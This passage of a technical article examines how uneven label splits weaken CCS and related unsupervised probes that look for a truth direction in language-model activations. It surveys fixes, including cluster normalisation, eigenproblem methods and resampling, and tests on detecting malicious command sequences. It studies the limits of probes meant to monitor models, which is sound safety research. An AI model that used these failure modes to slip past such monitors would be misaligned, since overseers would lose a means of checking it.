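| 100% | 0 | – | 50% | 0 |

At 90%, a probe that always answered "yes" would do better than one that had found the truth direction. But the two kinds of question are always 4 apart along the truth direction, so the AUROC stays at 99.8% as long as both occur. Only the threshold is wrong, and a few labelled questions would be enough to correct it.

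The falling variance in the last column is a more serious problem, because it makes the truth direction harder to find. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) shows that the second term of the loss pushes CCS towards directions with high variance. At 99%, truth contributes only 4% as much variance as at 50%, so CCS may find some other difference between the statements instead.

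Angsten and Hays tested CCS on two of the original datasets after making the labels uneven by removing some of the questions with one of the two answers. On IMDB film reviews, accuracy and AUROC both fell, and the drop became considerable at an 80/20 split. On RTE, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the drop became considerable at 90/10. The fall in AUROC on IMDB suggests that CCS found a worse direction, since a wrong threshold would not affect AUROC. Removing questions can also leave less training data, which may explain part of the decline. Angsten and Hays also say that CCS was surprisingly robust on some datasets.

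They give the example of asking whether a proposed plan would be catastrophic, where the answer should nearly always be "no". Rewording a random half of the questions to ask whether the plan is safe would balance the "yes" and "no" answers without requiring any labels. But if 99% of the plans were safe, statements that call a plan safe would be true 99% of the time, so CCS could learn to detect those statements instead of true ones.

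### Repairs and later tests

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) changed the subtraction step to deal with a different problem, distracting features in the text. The method groups the pairs by their average activations and subtracts separate "yes" and "no" averages within each group. It raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% when one of two random words was added to every prompt.

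The method does not correct for an uneven split between correct "yes" and "no" answers, and Laurito and colleagues assume an even split in their derivation. The method could also create the problem in data that is balanced overall. Suppose "yes" is correct for 90% of the questions in one group and 10% in another group of the same size. Over the whole dataset q is 50%, and ordinary subtraction gives 98% accuracy in the example above, while subtracting within each group gives 69%.

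Schouten and Bloem replace the training of CCS with an eigenvalue problem, which has an exact solution and does not depend on random starting weights. One version finds the direction along which the activations of the two statements in a pair are most strongly opposed. Its accuracy matched CCS's on datasets where CCS was reliable, and on the others it mostly fell between those of the best and worst CCS runs.

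This method also subtracts the group averages from the activations, so uneven answers weaken its signal too. Along the truth direction, the average product of the "yes" and "no" values is −4q(1 − q), which shrinks in magnitude from −1 at an even split to −0.36 at 90%. However, the method returns a ranked list of directions, so truth might still appear lower down. On COPA, a set of questions about cause and effect, the first direction tracked whether an answer was pleasant or unpleasant, while the second predicted the correct answer 70% of the time. Without labels, a researcher would still have to work out which direction tracked truth.

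The broadest test of imbalance comes from Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They trained CCS and several other methods on solutions to school mathematics problems, varying the share of correct solutions from 0% to 100%. CCS and a version of it based on principal components did much worse than on balanced data when all the solutions were correct, as the calculation above predicts, but about as well or better when all were incorrect.

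The calculation predicts equal harm in both cases, and Canavan and colleagues call the result surprising. The mismatch may arise because the calculation gives every statement the same strength of truth or falsehood. If the model represents some wrong solutions as much more wrong than others, this variation would remain after the subtraction and could reveal the truth direction. Correct solutions may vary less. The experiment did not test this explanation.

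A second task, telling safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones, is closer to the rare-event problems that motivate this research. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method had an AUROC above 0.75. This imbalance did not affect a probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers instead of the command data. That probe reached 0.87 with the larger of two Llama models but only 0.67 with the smaller one, below the 0.75 that CCS achieved on balanced data.

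These scores may overstate what the unsupervised methods could do without labels, because Canavan and colleagues used labels to choose which end of each direction meant "true". A probe could also partly separate safe sequences from malicious ones by detecting the weaker model's steps, since 58% of the safe sequences contained at least one step written by a weaker model and none of the malicious ones did. Canavan and colleagues tried the clustering method only on mathematics problems with a distracting opinion in the prompt, where it gave no appreciable improvement, and not on imbalanced data.

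They suggest using a weak classifier to guess the labels and then resampling the data to balance the guesses. Base rates limit how much this can achieve. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for 1% of questions, and the classifier detects 90% of these with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The correct answer is then "yes" for only 15% of the questions it marks "yes" and 0.1% of those it marks "no". In a sample drawn equally from both groups, about 8% of the correct answers would be "yes". This raises the variance due to truth about sevenfold but leaves the data far from balanced.
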